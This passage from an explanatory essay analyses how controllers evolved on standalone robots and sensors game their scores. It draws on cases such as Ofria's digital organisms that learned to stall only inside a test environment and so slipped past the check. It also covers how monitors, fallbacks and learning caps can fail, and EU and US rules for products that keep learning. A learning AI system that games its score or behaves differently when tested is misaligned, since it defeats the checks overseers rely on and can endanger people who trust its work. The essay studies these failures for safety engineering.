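The table gives an example with invented numbers. Each year, owners reject some controllers, and the manufacturer replaces these with copies of the ones that owners kept. Owners are slightly more likely to keep a controller with the hidden fault than a good one, because the faulty controller seems quicker.

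| | Good controllers | Visible fault | Hidden fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share at the start | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that an owner keeps it each year | 90% | 40% | 95% |
| Share after 5 years | 85.8% | 0.2% | 14.0% |
| Share after 20 years | 73% | almost none | 27% |

The visible fault nearly disappears within five years. The hidden one spreads slowly, and the manufacturer's records would show fewer complaints throughout.

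Users also select much less often than the algorithm does. A robot can run tens of thousands of trials a year, while its owner might reset it once or twice. Between resets, the score alone determines which controllers survive, and if the loophole is easy to reach, the robot may find it again within days. Resets therefore do more to stop an exploit from spreading between devices than to keep any one device free of it.

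Even a fault that users dislike can persist if it comes with something they want. In another case from the catalogue, researchers used the Aevol system to evolve digital organisms that secreted a substance useful to their neighbours. They then made secretion a greater handicap to the organisms producing it. Most populations soon lost the genes for secretion, but some kept them in every repeat of the experiment. In those populations, the secretion genes often overlapped with genes the organism needed to live, so a mutation could hardly remove one without destroying the other. Behaviours in a small neural network overlap in much the same way, since a single weight may affect both how a robot steers around furniture and how it treats the floor under the bed.

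## Noticing and repairing an exploit without a connection

In the catalogues, most exploits lasted only until a person looked at the result. When Karl Sims's creatures gained speed by falling over, he changed how he measured speed and ran the evolution again. Premise 6 is that nobody will notice and repair an exploit in time on a device that works alone. The premise would be false if designers could build a good enough substitute for that person into the device.

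### How researchers caught their exploits

Various clues gave the catalogued exploits away, and a small device could check for some of them.

| Case | What made the researchers suspicious | Could a lone device check for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Krcah's toppling pole | Scores nearly ten times better than before | Yes, with an upper limit on plausible scores |
| GenProg's deleted files | Many perfect scores at once | Yes, in the same way |
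| Feldt's aircraft brakes | Near-perfect solutions almost immediately | Only if the designer knows how long an honest search takes |
| Ellefsen's food-and-poison networks | Good results from networks with almost no connections | Only if the designer knows how large a network the task needs |
| Schoenauer's rock layers | An expert's glance at the picture | No |

Checking a score against an upper limit takes one comparison per trial. In the earlier example of the robot cleaner, careful driving scored 5 and fast reverse driving scored 10. An alarm for scores above 8 would catch the reversing, but it would miss the robot that scores exactly 8 by spinning its wheels against a wall. It could also go off when nothing is wrong, for example when a weeding robot gets implausibly high scores by working well in an unusually weedy field.

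Repairing an exploit requires finding the cause of the odd result, not just noticing it. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 student tournament in which programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by requesting moves extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed. Good play could have produced the same number of wins, so the cause became clear only from the opponents' crashes.

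In the video game *NERO*, robots climbed walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the game's engine. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots learned to walk around the walls. A device cannot make a correction like this on its own, because its only description of the task is the faulty score.

The device would have to search again even with a corrected score. A search of 5,000 trials takes five seconds in a simulation that runs a thousand trials per second. The robot that practises for two hours a day would need six weeks. If the corrected score also had a loophole, as Krcah's did, the robot would need another six.

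The manufacturer also cannot compare a disconnected device with others. In the earlier model, about 430 of 10,000 robots found a one-in-a-million loophole within a year. If the robots were connected, the manufacturer could see that a few hundred drew heavy blade current throughout every trial. One engineer could then correct the formula for all 10,000, including those that had not yet found the loophole. Without a connection, each robot must wait for its own service visit. If visits are a year apart, an exploit that starts at a random time lasts six months on average.

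### Ofria's organisms and the test chamber

Charles Ofria's experiment shows what can happen to an automatic check that nobody updates. He was studying how self-copying digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. The organisms could gain by becoming robust to harmful mutations, or by performing tasks that made their code run, and therefore copy itself, faster. Ofria wanted to study robustness alone, so he tried to block every mutation that sped up copying.

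The system paused at each mutation and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and left the others in the population. Copying rates stayed level at first, as Ofria expected, but later began to rise.

He discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so the test recorded no copying. In the normal environment, where the inputs varied, they copied faster than their ancestors.

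Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because the organisms performed the telltale tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could then use the task to copy itself faster.

A simple model shows why random testing did not end the problem. Suppose an organism does the task with probability *p* on each occasion. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p* and afterwards benefits a fraction *p* of the time, so its expected advantage is proportional to

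*p* × (1 − *p*).

If a mutant fails each test with probability *p*, its advantage under a single test is *p* × (1 − *p*), which is greatest, at 0.25, when *p* is one half. If each mutant had to pass ten independent tests, the advantage would be *p* × (1 − *p*)^10, which is greatest, at 0.035, when *p* is 1/11. A mutant with that *p* would still pass all ten tests 39% of the time, so the extra tests would reduce the advantage without removing it.

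Ofria eventually succeeded by tracking copying rates along each lineage and removing, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This probably worked because Ofria no longer relied on a single test before an organism entered the population.

The test itself selected for organisms that stalled on it, and they did not need to understand that they were being tested. Suppose that 1,000 mutants copy themselves faster than their parents, and one of them happens to carry code that stalls on the test inputs. The test deletes the other 999 and leaves that one. If it copies itself 10% faster than its neighbours in each generation, after 100 generations it has almost 14,000 times as many descendants as any one of them.

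A check built in at the factory could fail in the same way. Suppose the weeding robot tries each new controller on its charging dock and rejects any that holds the blade down for too long. If the dock has a lamp and the controller can sense light, a controller that raises the blade in bright light will pass and can then press the blade into the soil at dusk. Ofria saw his test fail and was able to revise it twice, but a robot without a connection would keep using the check it shipped with.

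The danger is smaller if the controller has no input that differs between the dock and the field. A robot also runs far fewer trials than a simulation, so it may never find a controller that behaves differently in the two places. As in Ofria's final remedy, the robot could measure a controller's behaviour during ordinary work and compare it with that of earlier controllers. But the weeding robot cannot count dead weeds, so it lacks a direct measure like the copying rates in Ofria's system.

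### Relearning that waits for a low score

The relearning threshold that Mannan and colleagues proposed for CLAN saves energy and spares the device many bad trials, but a controller that games its score never triggers a new search.

Over time, the scheme can also replace honest controllers with gaming ones. Suppose that 1% of completed searches end in gaming, and that conditions change once a month. Each change lowers the scores of honest controllers enough to start a new search, but a controller that presses its blade into the soil still scores well. After five years and 60 changes, the share of devices with a gaming controller is

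1 − 0.99^60 = 45%.

If both honest and gaming controllers were replaced at each change, the gaming share would stay at 1%. It rises because only honest controllers are replaced, and each replacement is another chance to find the loophole. Exploits that depend on local conditions are an exception, since a change would lower their scores too.

Replacing controllers on a fixed schedule would avoid this build-up, but the device would discard good controllers and spend more of its life on trials. Each new search would have to start without the old population, or it might select the same exploit again.

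### A second measure, kept out of selection

A device could compare its score with another measurement. For example, the weeding robot could photograph the ground before and after each pass and check whether there was less green. Two colour photographs of 160 by 120 pixels take about 115 KB, so memory is not a serious obstacle, though a camera adds cost, uses power and needs a clean lens.

The best evidence for this approach comes from the physical circuits, where an oscilloscope revealed the gaming. But a person chose where to connect the oscilloscope and interpreted the trace, and the robot would have to do both automatically.

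The robot's response to a failed check matters as much as the check itself. Suppose the loophole is so easy to find that half of all searches end in gaming. Suppose also that every honest controller passes the photograph check, and that 2% of gaming controllers pass too, because the mud they splash on the lens makes the picture less green.

| Response to a failed check | Learned controller does the task | Gaming, undetected | Gaming, flagged for a technician | Back on the factory controller |
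|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Record the failure | 50% | 1% | 49% | 0% |
| Stop learning and restore the factory controller | 50% | 1% | 0% | 49% |
| Keep searching until a controller passes | 98% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Searching until a controller passes the check gives by far the most working robots. But it also makes the check part of the score, because the robot selects the highest-scoring controller that passes. Every controller in use has passed, so a pass no longer helps to tell a good controller from one that splashes mud.

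The 98% also depends on mud-splashing staying rare among gaming controllers. If the robot breeds from controllers that passed, mud-splashing may become more common. If half of the gaming controllers passed instead of 2%, a third of the robots would end up gaming undetected. The risk is greater if the robot adds the amount of green to its score, because even a little mud then raises the score slightly, and the search can improve mud-splashing in small steps.

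Even restoring the factory controller is a form of selection, because it removes one controller and keeps another, but the selection is weak if it happens rarely. A monthly check can remove at most 12 controllers a year, whereas a check on every trial could influence 43,800 decisions. A designer who wants the second measure to remain informative should therefore use it rarely and let a person read the results.

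### Limits on actions and varied tests

Fixed limits can reduce the harm from an exploit even if the device doesn't detect it. The motor software might raise the weeding blade whenever it has been down for three seconds, whatever the controller outputs. This needs only a timer and enforcement code that evolution cannot change. But a controller could get around the limit by briefly lifting the blade every three seconds.

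Limits helped in the cases the catalogues describe. GenProg's users forbade certain behaviours, and Cheney's team set a minimum body size. But they chose these limits after seeing the exploits, whereas a manufacturer has to choose them before the device leaves the factory.

Varying the test conditions helps against exploits that depend on a pattern in the tests. Ellefsen's team solved its problem by presenting food and poison in random order, but random inputs only partly solved Ofria's. A lone robot cannot rearrange a field, but it can vary the time of day, the starting place and the length of a trial. Repeating trials under different conditions leaves time to test fewer candidates, and it does not catch an exploit that works in all of them.

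### An earlier controller and a cap on learning

A device can keep its factory controller in memory that evolution cannot overwrite. This needs little space, since one network in the GeneSys design takes up less than 7 KB on average.

The robot's score cannot be used to decide when to return to the factory controller, because the exploit scores higher. One option is to run the factory controller for a day each month and compare the photographs taken under each controller. This takes about 3% of the robot's working time and partly replaces the missing comparison with other devices. It fails if the factory controller no longer suits the conditions, which may be why the robot started learning.

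A device needs only a counter to cap its own learning. In the lottery model, a cap of 5,000 trials lowers the robot's chance of finding a one-in-a-million loophole within a year from 4% to 0.5%. For a one-in-10,000 loophole, the chance falls from 99% to 39%, which is still high. The cap also stops the device from adapting later. If the device reaches the cap while running a controller that exploits a loophole, it keeps that controller permanently.

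Nobody appears to have tested a factory fallback or a learning cap as protection against gaming on a robot that evolves in the field. The arguments for them rest on how the algorithms work and on ordinary engineering practice.

### Logs and feedback from the user

If the robot keeps a log, a technician can later look for exploits that nobody was there to observe. At 16 bytes per trial, a year of practice fills about 0.7 MB, which is nearly half of the 1.5 MB on the GeneSys chip but very little of a separate memory card. A log of scores alone would show an exploit as a success, so the robot should also store raw sensor readings and some pictures. The technician still has to know what a week of work without exploits looks like, and the log can't prevent damage that happens before the visit.

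The user can notice a problem sooner, and a button marked "bad job" would cost almost nothing. *Incorporating user feedback in embodied evolution* (Kemeling and Haasdijk, 2017) addresses the general idea, but a two-page conference paper is little to base a product on. If the robot asked for one judgement per hundred trials, its owner would have to answer 438 times a year. People who guide an evolutionary search often get tired and make mistakes, and the owner of a robot in a remote field may not see its work at all.

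A program could learn to predict the user's judgement and so request it less often. *Modeling User Selection in Quality Diversity* (2019) used a model of a user's choices to detect when a search was drifting away from those choices, then added a penalty to the score to pull it back. The paper tested this method on a planning task and on evolving neural networks for control. The penalty makes the predicted judgement part of the score, so selection will favour any controller that the model wrongly predicts the user would choose. The simulated hand that only seemed to grasp its object exploited a learned model of human preferences in this way.

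### Whether anyone needs to watch

Bredeche and colleagues argue that a user cannot be expected to monitor a robot's learning closely. Close supervision may be impossible in the places where a self-adapting robot is most useful. They also want to restrict the adaptation as little as possible, since restrictions can prevent effective learning. They suggest using interactive evolution to build models of what users require as one possible approach.

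Small, low-power devices can often do little direct physical harm, which is one argument for not watching them. A 10 kg robot moving at one metre per second has 5 joules of kinetic energy, about half that of a 1 kg bag of sugar after a one-metre fall. A blade can concentrate that energy, but fixed limits on speed and force can make many such devices fairly safe.

A device that uses very little power can still do serious harm if people rely on its work. Suppose a battery-powered sensor in a mine evolves a schedule for switching on its gas detector, and its score rewards saving energy and avoiding false alarms. A controller that leaves the detector off gets an excellent score. A similar failure in a robot cleaner would leave a floor dirty, but here miners could die because they believe the device is checking the air.

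Premise 6 is therefore likely to hold for a remote device whose only check is its own score. It is much less certain for a device with an independent measurement, a factory controller and regular service visits, although no field trials show how well that combination works. With a robot cleaner in a living room, the owner will eventually notice most visible faults.

### What the law asks of products that keep learning

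The European Union's AI Act has rules for products that continue to learn after sale, but only if they count as "high-risk". Its rule on robustness, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires makers to reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The Act says robustness "may" be achieved through backup or fail-safe plans, so a backup factory controller is optional.

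*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes a feedback loop as a cycle in which a model's outputs change the data it later receives. The cleaner that jammed its own bumper arguably fits this description, because its driving changed the readings that scored later controllers. The Roomba that drove backwards fits less well, because its sensors had a gap from the start. The Act requires makers to declare the product's accuracy and how they measure it. If they used the device's own score as that measure, a controller that gamed the score would meet the declared accuracy.

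The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment when a high-risk product undergoes a "substantial modification" after sale. Changes through learning do not count as one if the maker determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. *Recital 128* adds that the first assessment must have covered those changes.

A manufacturer can specify in advance the algorithm, the limits on actions and an acceptable range of performance, but not which controller evolution will find. An exploit is by definition unforeseen by the designer. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), points out that manufacturers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad definition could cover almost any evolved controller, but the manufacturer would then have to show that all of them comply. The EU's AI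 Office was still preparing guidelines on this question in June 2026.

CERRE also describes a hospital program that estimates the risk of surgery. An update that follows a change plan declared in advance would probably not count as a substantial modification. Yet it could shift the risk scores enough to disrupt two other, unchanged programs that use them. Robots that exchange controllers could pose a similar problem, because each could stay within its own plan while the group's behaviour changes.

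These rules do not yet apply. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council of the EU (2026) attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The new dates depend on the product:

| Product | How the high-risk rules apply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as critical infrastructure | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
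| AI safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices | Directly | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | Through new requirements in the EU's separate Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

Many working robots would probably come under the machinery rules. According to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the change was meant to spare manufacturers from complying with two sets of rules. The Commission must carry over the relevant requirements on robustness, but Article 43 is not on the list of provisions to carry over. AI that only improves performance or convenience counts as a safety component only if its failure would endanger health or safety, so the controller of an ordinary robot cleaner may fall outside the high-risk rules altogether.

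If a manufacturer sells the first unit of a high-risk model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. The Council's explanation of this exemption does not address devices that redesign their own controllers.

The Act also relies on monitoring after sale, which a recital reproduced by the AI Act Explorer describes as key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn. Manufacturers must report serious incidents, such as deaths or serious damage to property, but a field that the robot has failed to weed would seldom count as one. They also may not hear about a problem with a disconnected device until somebody visits it.

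In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration takes a similar approach to medical devices that use AI. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and validate them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. A disconnected device that evolved its own controller would have to carry out the validation itself, using a test the manufacturer had fixed before sale.
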